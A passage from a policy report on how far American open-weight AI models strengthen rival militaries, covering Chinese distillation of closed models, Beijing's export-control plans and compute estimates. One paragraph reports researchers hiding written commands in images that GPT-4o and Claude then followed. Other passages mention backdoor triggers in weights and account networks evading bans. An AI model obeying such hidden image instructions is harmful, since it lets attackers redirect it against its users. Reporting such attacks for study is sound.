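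Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, quotes the researchers' finding of "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The result is strong, but the task was narrow and GPT-3.5 was already old when the researchers' paper appeared in 2025, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with it in 2022. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. Neither reports that the unit uses the model in its daily work.

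Two other projects also used closed American models. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a text classifier. They suggested using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content, which is closer to policing than to war. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They used InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to generate eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained their own model on the results. They reported that its performance improved greatly.

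Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models, which is harder to teach than the right answers. The Xidian project fits that description because it was about distilling step-by-step reasoning. The code project mainly copied the skill of writing summaries, and the Haiku project used Claude as a source of examples.

Reuters reported no link between an American model and the two projects closest to a battlefield, so neither is evidence that American AI helped the PLA. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could help with navigation and targeting after communications failed. Distillation is a common way to make a small model from a large one, but the large one may be the researchers' own. A team at the Academy of Military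 Science put a target-recognition model on tactical hardware for a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

Some other papers in Cheung's review are about attacking models. A group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide a model's origins, but Cheung's own note describes a way to hide tampering with a model that several parties train together, not a way to copy an American one. The total of more than 80 papers and patents therefore overstates how often Chinese military researchers have distilled American models.

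### What keeping a model closed did not prevent

A PLA unit had the same problem as the allied forces that want open weights: it could not send secrets to an outside server. It solved this by training a Chinese model on answers from GPT-3.5, an American model whose weights OpenAI never published. The unit could then run the Chinese model on its own network to do one of the jobs GPT-3.5 could do.

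A closed developer can make this harder. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and it monitors use for breaches of its rules. OpenAI's current policies prohibit intelligence and national security work without its approval, and they prohibit using its outputs to build competing models. These measures work best against large campaigns, and even those are hard to stop. Just Security reports that the Chinese company MiniMax exchanged more than 13 million messages with Claude, and that one network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. A military laboratory that only wants to copy one skill would presumably need far fewer messages, which would be harder to notice.

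But a rival gets much less from distilling a model than from having its weights. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected abilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system, not the full range of a frontier model. A unit that downloads an open model gets all of its abilities, including ones the unit wasn't looking for. Keeping a model closed therefore still limits what a rival gets, but estimates of the harm from an open release should exclude what the rival could have taken from a closed model anyway.

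The PLA may also benefit indirectly from American models. It has been asking suppliers for systems that run DeepSeek and Qwen, and McFaul and Bresnick note in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that Chinese laboratories reportedly distilled some of these models from American ones. In tests by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, answers from Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation but don't prove it, since a model can also pick up such statements from chatbot conversations posted on the web. Moonshot has denied building Kimi K3 by distillation.

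### Russia

According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russian developers adapt foreign open models, including Llama, France's Mistral, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. Russia does not try to compete at the frontier of AI. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin insisted that defence and the security services use only Russian AI, but a Russian application can still contain a foreign model.

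It is less clear how far the armed forces have got with language models. The summary of CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* says that Russian developers "actively adapt" Llama and other open models for military use. The body of the paper says only that the military "will likely" draw on the same models, an inference from job advertisements and civilian practice. Russian specialists rate their military's text-processing AI at level 1 to 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means early research, and no certified system is in operational use. Commanders spend more than half of their time planning an operation on paperwork, so a good language model could be useful to them.

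Russian specialists rate AI for images and sound at 6 to 9, and some of it is already used in combat. Ukrainian military intelligence says that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can search for and select targets by itself. CSIS thinks Russia has probably fielded the drone as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to such weapons, but it has recovered examples and published photographs of their parts. The V2U's computer uses an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module on a Chinese-made circuit board, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

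The Jetson chip in Russia's V2U drone is the strongest evidence that American AI technology has reached a rival's weapon in combat. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems. More than half came from US-based companies, including 57% of the processors, while Chinese companies supplied less than 9%. Jetson modules run models from any developer, so the hardware is not enough to identify who made the model that picks the V2U's targets. It could be an American open model, a Chinese model or a Russian one.

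### Iran and North Korea

In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence examined a Shahed-136 attack drone with thermal-imaging guidance that had recently begun to reach Russian forces. Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys Unknown Drone Model With Mobile Network Control* reports that the drone carried an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin computer and that its materials and build quality pointed to an Iranian factory. As with the V2U, the computer alone does not show that an American AI model guided the drone.

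North Korea is experimenting with AI in drones and other autonomous systems, though some of this work is still at an early stage, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026). Since the late 1990s, it has also worked on its own image recognition and object tracking for machines with little computing power, according to a South Korean government institute cited in MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025).

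North Korea's use of language models is easier to observe because much of it takes place on foreign platforms. Its IT workers hide their identities to get jobs at foreign companies and send the wages home. An investigator watched one worker copy the live subtitles of an interview into a language model and use its answers to respond to technical questions. The regime can spend this income on weapons, but also on civilian projects such as ports. North Korean hackers have also used Google's closed Gemini model to seek information on South Korea's military, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*.

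North Korea may be moving towards models it can run itself. Paubox reports that Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency, has set up software for running language models on the group's own machines, where no provider can see its requests. The finding comes from one South Korean security company, Genians, and has not been independently confirmed (cyberwarrior76, in *THE OFFLINE TURN*). 38 North notes that North Korean operators often reuse open-source projects with few changes, so published weights would suit their habits.

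### How far the Chinese record can be trusted

Most of the evidence on China comes from documents that Chinese institutions chose to publish, which leaves out secret work. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between an experiment and its publication, so papers from 2024 to 2026 mostly describe work on models from 2023 and 2024. That delay would explain why ChatBIT used an early Llama and Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5. Chinese researchers also have reasons to keep quiet about using American models, because admitting it might raise legal problems and would undercut Beijing's claims of technological self-reliance. Cheung therefore treats the published work as a minimum estimate of what China can do.

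That is a reasonable guide to which models Chinese researchers have tried, but a less reliable one to military strength, because a prototype that works in a paper may never reach a unit, or may fail when it does. There is no public record of soldiers relying on any of the Chinese projects that reportedly used an American model. The evidence that American open models have strengthened rivals therefore has the same weakness as the evidence that they have strengthened allies, which also consists largely of trials and announcements.

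Purchasing requests are a better sign of what the PLA wants, because a unit that publishes one has decided to look for a supplier. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024. But a request does not show that the unit received the system or that the system worked. McFaul and Bresnick caution that such documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

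Searches for the names of American models may miss some of their uses. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, for research with Qwen-32B and a model it called DeepSeek-70B. McFaul and Bresnick cite the request as evidence of demand for American chips. The only model of that size that DeepSeek had published was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained on answers from its R1 model. If the laboratory meant that model, it wanted to run an American open model five months after Meta released it, and nothing in the request indicated Meta's part in it.

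## How much does an American release add to what a rival already has?

An American open-weight model strengthens a rival only if it does something better than the models the rival can already use. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one, so another American release at the current level would add little to what the Chinese army can download at home. That would change if American open models overtook Chinese models, as US policy intends, or if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing theirs.

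### How to measure the gain

A simple formula expresses a force's marginal gain from a release. Let R be what the force can do with the new model, and A what it can do with the best alternative that it can get and is willing to use. Then:

marginal gain = max(R, A) − A

If the new model is no better than the alternative, the gain is zero. If it is better, the gain is R − A, the new model's value minus the alternative's. The gain cannot be negative, because a force can ignore a model it has no use for.

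Everyone can download an open model on the same day, but how much a force gains depends on what it already has. When America led, Withers (2024) pointed out in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that countries with weaker models benefit disproportionately from being able to use, build on and copy foreign ones, so American releases could help rivals more than friends. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so by the same reasoning China would gain less from an American release than countries with weaker models would.

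R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a defence of open models, argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to find another way. That is a good question, but easier access also helps an army. If a unit can download something it would need a year to build, it saves that year, and any estimate of A should include the time saved.

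A convenient way to compare models is by how many months they are behind the best closed model. If a force's best alternative is nine months behind and the new release is four months behind, the release lets the force do now what it would otherwise have had to wait about five months to do.

### A worked example

This example rounds Raschka's lags to three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon's Ergo. The other figures are assumptions, including a 12-month lag for the best open model from any other country. One ally refuses Chinese models, a second is willing to use them, and a third has access to the best closed model, which is zero months behind by definition. The table shows how many months each force would gain from an American release in three situations.

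| Force | Today's gaps: American model 6 months behind, Chinese 3 | American model 1 month behind, Chinese 3 | American model 6 months behind, no new Chinese releases for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Russia, Iran, North Korea | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Ally that uses Chinese open models | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Ally that refuses Chinese models | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Ally with the best closed model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

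Given the current gaps between American and Chinese models, an American open-weight release adds nothing to what rivals already have, because Russia, Iran and North Korea can download Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, as easily as the Chinese army can. The release helps only allies that refuse to use Chinese models.

That ally gains from the American release only as long as it refuses to use Kimi. The release solves a real problem if the ally refuses because it fears a hidden trigger in its targeting software, but if it refuses only because Washington asked it to, the release makes up for a disadvantage that Washington created.

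The ally with the best closed model gains control over its software but no capability from the American open model, provided its access to the closed one is secure. The events of June 2026 showed that it may not be. If a government order cut off its hosted model, the ally would fall back to a model 12 months behind the frontier, or six months behind if it had kept a copy of the American open one. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, and a six-month advantage on those days averages out to only about nine days of progress over a year. That average is a poor measure of the copy's value, because a force may need it most in a war.

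### What Chinese forces already use

The zeros for China assume that its army can and does use Chinese models. In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an article carried by BusinessWorld. A dozen tenders issued by PLA bodies that year indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one referred to Qwen. The arms maker NORINCO had unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University, which does military aviation research, had filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions when facing small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

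Some of the claims are doubtful. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional planning team would need 48 hours. That team would have to finish a scenario about every 17 seconds, which is too fast for careful human planning. Reuters could not verify the claim or establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

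Like the records of Chinese work with Llama, these documents are better evidence of interest than of military effect. But Chinese units can get a good domestic model and prefer to use one, which is enough to limit what an American release adds. Beijing wants to depend less on Western technology, so the PLA may not switch to an American model that is only slightly better. The PLA also has the same reason to fear hidden triggers in American weights that Western forces have to fear them in Chinese weights. It would gain nothing from running American models if it refused them altogether, but ChatBIT and the other Llama projects suggest that Chinese military researchers are not that strict, at least in experiments.

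A senior engineer at Zhipu applied similar reasoning to China's own releases in a July 2026 interview with Cheung and Wang. The engineer said that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has the computing power but already has stronger models, so by the formula above, its marginal gain from a Chinese release is zero.

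The engineer's employer publishes its models and has an interest in this conclusion. The argument also leaves out countries that have plenty of computing power but no stronger model. But it is a sound account of what the main rival gains, and it applies equally to an American release as long as the Chinese army has something better, as it does in Ergo's case.

### An American model close to the frontier

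Now suppose an American developer publishes a model only one month behind the best closed one. Every rival gains two months, and so does an ally that had been content with Kimi. The ally that refuses Chinese models gains 11 months, while the ally with the best closed model again gains only control.

Releasing an American open model starts to harm the United States when that model overtakes the best Chinese open one. Until then, improving it helps allies that refuse Chinese models and gives rivals nothing. If it goes from six months behind to three, for example, such an ally gains three months. Once it has overtaken the Chinese model, any further improvement helps rivals as much as that ally.

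China might gain less than two months, because its army may have models that Chinese companies have not published. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Russia, Iran and North Korea would gain the full two months unless China had shared unpublished models with them.

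Two months is also a short time for an army to adopt a new model. The Pentagon took about six months to move 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models. A better Chinese model might come out before the PLA had finished testing the American one. A cyber unit could benefit sooner, since it can start using a new model to look for software flaws almost immediately.

A few weeks' difference in release date can also determine whether rivals gain anything. A closed model reached Kimi K3's score in late April, 95 days before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. The first closed model to reach the score of Amazon's Ergo was Fable 5, in June, so by this measure Ergo is nearly seven weeks ahead of Kimi K3. But Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, four weeks after Moonshot had published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon had published it in October, rivals would have gained those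 seven weeks, unless another Chinese open model had already overtaken Kimi K3.

### If Beijing stopped open releases

The last column of the table is for a case in which Chinese companies have published no new weights for a year. Existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work, but they would be 15 months behind, so a force without access to newer Chinese models would do better with the assumed model from another country, which is 12 months behind. An American model six months behind would give Russia, Iran and North Korea the same gain as it would give the ally that refuses Chinese models.

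China's army would keep its access to new domestic models and gain nothing. But the other three rivals would come to depend on American open models, even though those models were no closer to the frontier than before. If American developers then published a better model every few months, these rivals would get each improvement on the same day as America's allies.

Beijing could prevent much of this by supplying weights privately to governments it wanted to help. Russia would be an obvious candidate, while Iran and North Korea might have to accept whatever terms China offered. Third countries that had built on Qwen would also need a new base for their next models. That would strengthen the case for an American release, even as the risk of releasing one increased.

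### Beijing's plans for tiered limits

Chinese officials and legal scholars discussed such limits throughout 2026. At a May roundtable organised by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Companies could publish basic and general-purpose technology after filing it with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. The core technology most important to national security would in principle stay closed.

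Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that companies must not publish. The list would include models whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. In August, Cheung and Wang wrote that tiered control was still under discussion among legal scholars and in the Communist Party's media, but seemed to be gaining support.

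By then the government was considering limits of its own. In July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that the restrictions might cover both open and closed models.

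On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The targets include top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and paid services, but the controls would apply when a company deployed a model containing restricted technology abroad. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. The controls would not cover technology that companies had already published, AsiaOne reported.

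The strictest part of the draft bans exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). That supports the assumption that China's army would keep good models of its own whatever happened to open releases.

Analysts disagree on how far Beijing will go in restricting open models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) considered it unlikely that China's most powerful models would remain freely downloadable. Vivek Chilukuri, in the CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, saw the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open weights. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI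 (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of models but was not doing so.

Later events fit Thorbecke's view best. On 22 October a social media account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). On 4 November, 19 days after the ministry published its draft, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

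In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) expects Chinese officials to restrict releases only when security risks they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may also expect any new danger to appear in America first, which would give them time to block a Chinese release.

If Webster is right, Beijing is less likely to impose a general ban than to withhold particular models it considers dangerous, possibly including those most useful for cyberattack. Russia, Iran and North Korea would still have ordinary Chinese models for paperwork and translation, so an American release would help them mainly if it had the abilities Beijing was withholding. A licensing system would also let China supply a model to Russia while denying it to Japan. The United States gives up the ability to choose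 who gets a model when an American company publishes its weights.

### What rivals can learn from a weaker model

The worked example counts only the benefit of running a model, but a rival can also study it. Published weights necessarily reveal a model's architecture, or how its calculations fit together, and let outsiders experiment with improvements. Withers argued that insights into architecture and training can matter longer than the weights, which lose value once someone publishes a better model.

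Llama is the main example. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama and its architecture. According to Withers, leading laboratories used Meta's architecture and training process to train their own models, which performed about as well. NTIA warned in 2024 that such lessons could support rivals' long-term research on technology with both civilian and military uses.

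Chinese laboratories probably have less to learn from American open models today than they did in 2023. Their own open models now lead, and American developers often build on them. An American developer can also release a model's weights without revealing how it trained the model. But an American model with a lower overall score could still contain a useful idea, such as a way to process long documents with less computation. China would then gain something from the release, though nobody has a good way to express that gain in months of progress.

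A rival can also use a release as a base for further training. Withers recommended that the US government regularly check whether adversaries have secret data that could turn a leading open model into a threat. He was especially concerned about cyber operations. The scarcity of public examples of working attacks had helped keep models from becoming good at carrying them out, but a state may have a large private collection.

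The same data would also work with a Chinese model, so the American release adds only the difference between the two models after training. That difference may be small, since training on military documents let EdgeRunner AI's small model compete with GPT-5 on some military questions. If good data can improve a small model that much on a specialised task, starting from a base model that is two months better may not matter much. This reduces the gain for allies with good military data as well as for rivals.

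### Where general scores can mislead

An estimate of how many months a model is behind the frontier is also only as meaningful as the tests it is based on. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to compare all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

The choice of benchmark can considerably change the measured gap between open and closed models. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, began with Artificial Analysis's headline index, on which the gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found an average gap of just under five months, with almost no change over time. Raschka took measurements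 on that December date, using a different index from the same firm, and found that the best open model was still about three months behind.

None of these benchmarks measures military value. Comparing overall scores can also miss a gain, because a force can use a different model for each task. Suppose Kimi is three months behind the frontier at both writing code and interpreting images, while an American model is 11 months behind at code and one month behind at images. The American model averages six months behind, so the method in the worked example would put the rival's gain at zero. But the rival would keep Kimi for code and use the American model for images, gaining two months on that task. Even if the benchmarks covered the right tasks in the right proportions, comparing average scores could understate the gain, though it could never overstate it.

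Size also matters, because Kimi's score is irrelevant for a drone or laptop that cannot run it. The PLA laboratory that wanted to run "DeepSeek-70B", probably a version of Llama, could have chosen a much larger and stronger DeepSeek model. American developers have done relatively well with small and medium-sized models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so a rival might gain from an American model of that size even while Chinese open models lead overall.

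The comparison with the frontier may be misleading too. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The gap in public rankings is only three or four months. Liang may have been describing what Chinese companies could build next rather than how their existing models scored, and he had reason to emphasise to investors the need for more computing power. But if American laboratories have private models far ahead of anything in China, releasing one would give the PLA much more than the two months in the example.

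### Leading in open models without helping rivals

The argument that rivals already have something better works only while American open models trail Chinese ones. The White House and the companies that signed July's open letter with Microsoft want the best American open model to be ahead of every Chinese one. If they succeed, rivals will gain from each release, and supporters of that goal will no longer be able to cite Kimi as evidence that releases are harmless.

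In reply to Reuters' questions about DeepSeek, a State Department spokesperson said that Washington would pursue an inclusive strategy on American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", BusinessWorld reported. The government can try to pursue both aims with chips and hosted models, but not with published weights.

In 2024 Withers suggested a compromise in which the United States, while its lead lasted, could encourage the spread of models "near or slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. In the worked example, an American model that exactly matched the best Chinese open model would be three months behind the frontier. It would advance the ally that refuses Chinese models by nine months without advancing rivals. A slightly better model might advance rivals by a few weeks.

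The suggestion still makes sense in 2026, because American companies have closed models at every level between Ergo and the frontier. But those companies would have to agree to publish some of them. They would also find it hard to match Chinese releases precisely, since they don't know when the next one will come out or how good it will be. If Beijing stopped open releases, matching the best Chinese open model would limit American releases to the level of an ageing Kimi model, which would soon be of little use to allies.

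Chinese laboratories built on Llama and still overtook American open models by the end of 2024, and using Llama may have saved them time. This gives little support to Withers's other suggestion, that rivals' use of American models might have a benefit because it could tempt them to neglect their own.

The same problem affects the effort to win users away from Chinese models. People who choose a model for its quality will choose an American one when it is the best they can download, but that is also when rivals gain from it. OpenAI's gpt-oss won many users without being the best open model overall, but a rival that needs a model of that size can use it too.

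American developers can avoid this conflict only by offering allies things that rivals don't get from the weights. They could send engineers to help a defence ministry install and adapt a model, share security updates and test results with the ministry in confidence, or make sure the model works with the American systems its forces already use. Chinese companies already compete partly this way, as 01.AI did when it helped Kazakhstan build its national model.

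## Which armed forces can get the most out of the same weights?

Rivals can download open models too, but supporters of release expect the United States and its allies to make better use of the same weights. That is plausible for the United States, but it already has closed models better than any its companies publish, so its skill with AI adds little to the case for release. The case therefore depends on whether allied forces can do more with a published model than Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean forces can. Most allies have less computing power and fewer AI engineers than China, though some have other advantages, such as recent combat experience, access to the best chips and American help.

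### Two theories of who benefits

The idea of adoption capacity comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of his book of that name, a state needs two things to adopt a military innovation. It needs the money to buy or build it, and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate. Expensive innovations stay with rich states, while those that require an army to reorganise favour armies that can. A state that cannot afford an innovation may instead ally with one that can.

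An open model is free to download, so by Horowitz's reasoning it should spread widely, and how armed forces are organised should largely determine which of them gain from it. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine. He thought commercial AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gap between strong and weak ones. But he also saw that computing costs might exclude all but the wealthiest countries.

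Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, doubt that weaker forces will catch up easily, because they expect a general-purpose technology to favour armies whose countries have a strong civilian industry in it. Such technologies keep improving, have many uses and depend on changes in other technologies. Factories, for example, gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, and the full effect on manufacturing appeared only in the 1920s, about 50 years after the first industrial dynamo. Armies rely on civilian industry for the engineers and suppliers that such changes require.

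Ding and Dafoe's main example is the electrification of the British and Russian armed forces. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit electricity across its forces. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia was behind Britain in many other ways, so they also compared how the two countries adopted submarines, a narrower technology. This comparison makes their argument more careful, but the argument still relies heavily on one historical case.

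If AI is compared to electricity, downloading a model is like buying a dynamo, which Ding and Dafoe do not count as adopting electricity. Their theory favours the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries. It implies that American allies as a group have no advantage over China, and that most are at a disadvantage.

### Running one copy

Whether a force can run a model at all depends mainly on memory, because its chips normally have to hold every weight. The calculation is:

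memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often shorten the weights to about four bits each, which saves a lot of memory with a small loss of accuracy. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's (2026) version for its own chips needs about 1.6 terabytes, partly because some weights keep more bits.

| Model | Weights | Size of file | Hardware that can hold it |
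|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 14 gigabytes | One device with 16 gigabytes of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 65 gigabytes | One 80-gigabyte chip |
| Kimi K3, NVIDIA version | 2.8 trillion | 1,600 gigabytes | One server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, two with eight 128-gigabyte chips each, or three with eight 80-gigabyte chips each |

The gpt-oss figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. NVIDIA tested Kimi K3 on a single server with eight B300s. The two- and three-server options are calculations based only on memory capacity, and both leave some room for the text the model is processing.

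Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so the chips for one copy of Kimi K3 cost about $320,000. Almost any national army could afford that. Allies can generally buy the chips legally, while Iran or North Korea would have to smuggle in one to three servers. China also has its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model.

Small states can run useful models on much cheaper equipment. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a system that answers questions using official documents and runs four-bit models on one machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. To save memory, the system limits each request to 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, including the documents. That is enough for a question about a maintenance manual, but not for comparing hundreds of intelligence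 reports at once.

### Running thousands of copies

One copy of a model can serve only a small part of a large organisation at once. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of its weights, about 4%, for each token. But it uses different ones from token to token, so the chips still have to hold them all. The memory needed determines the minimum hardware, and the speed of the chips largely determines how many people can use the model at once. NVIDIA set its test server to handle up to 32 requests at a time. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running the model.

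To serve 1.3 million users, as many as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has, the PLA would need roughly 1.5% of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. This rough calculation assumes that 1% of users send a request at the same moment. At 32 requests per server, those 13,000 requests would take about 400 servers, or 3,250 B300 chips. A Huawei Ascend 950 can do about one-seventh as many calculations per second as a B300, so the PLA would need about 22,000 of them.

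The real number could be much higher. Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's, and half of the chips it makes this year are 950PRs, whose slower memory suits them better to processing long prompts than to generating answers. But even if the PLA needed three times as many chips, that would be less than 5% of Huawei's output.

AI agents could use far more computing power. If each of those 13,000 users had 100 agents working on different parts of an intelligence problem, the PLA would need 2.2 million Huawei chips, more than Huawei makes in a year. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop Chinese officers from using an open model for translation and reports, but they could limit how much intelligence the PLA can process with large teams of agents.

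Chinese military researchers also try to reduce the computing power they need. They credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on less powerful Huawei processors, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

### How short of chips is China?

Accounts differ on what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors about China's shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report him as saying that China as a whole has 5% of America's computing power. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports instead that DeepSeek was getting comparable results with about 5% of the leading American companies' computing power. Zhang also puts DeepSeek's lag at 12 to 18 months, while Cheung and Wang put it at two years. Zhang relied on minutes that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed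 as authentic.

Epoch AI expects the chips that Huawei makes in 2026 to have as much computing power as 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects NVIDIA to produce. This compares two companies rather than two countries, and Chinese companies also use NVIDIA chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad.

Liang reportedly said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from NVIDIA. Epoch AI's figures imply about two for the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022, and nearly seven for the B300. The difference may be smaller when a model is generating answers, because that depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950DT may offer as much memory speed for the money as the B300.

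China's disadvantage is therefore greater in training frontier models than in running finished ones. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, so chip controls do less to slow its spread through Chinese industry. For the same reason, chip controls should do less to slow its spread through the PLA.

### Smuggled servers and rented chips

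Chinese military researchers still get some American chips. In March 2026 Baptista reported that four Chinese universities, two of them linked to the PLA, had bought servers containing restricted chips over the previous year. Beihang University bought a workstation with four NVIDIA A100s, and the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight. It was unclear how the sellers had obtained them. A week earlier, US prosecutors had charged three people with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology into China.

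The two universities' purchases were small. The largest A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even Harbin's eight chips could not hold Kimi K3, although one could run gpt-oss-120b. The 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would also have been too few for Kimi K3. But the laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would fit on two H100s, and the other 14 could have helped with fine-tuning or run more copies.

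McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of procurement documents from 2023 to 2026 that requested advanced American-designed AI hardware. In July 2024, one PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 chips. The documents do not show how much American hardware the PLA actually uses.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese customers from getting round the controls by using data centres in other countries, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance,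 which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 16,000 units.

The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, enough to run about 30 copies of Kimi K3 at 24 chips each. The rule may make it much harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model abroad, but a data centre below the threshold can still offer Chinese customers enough computing power to run a large model. Other export controls may forbid the data centre's operator to serve a military customer, if the operator knows who the customer is.

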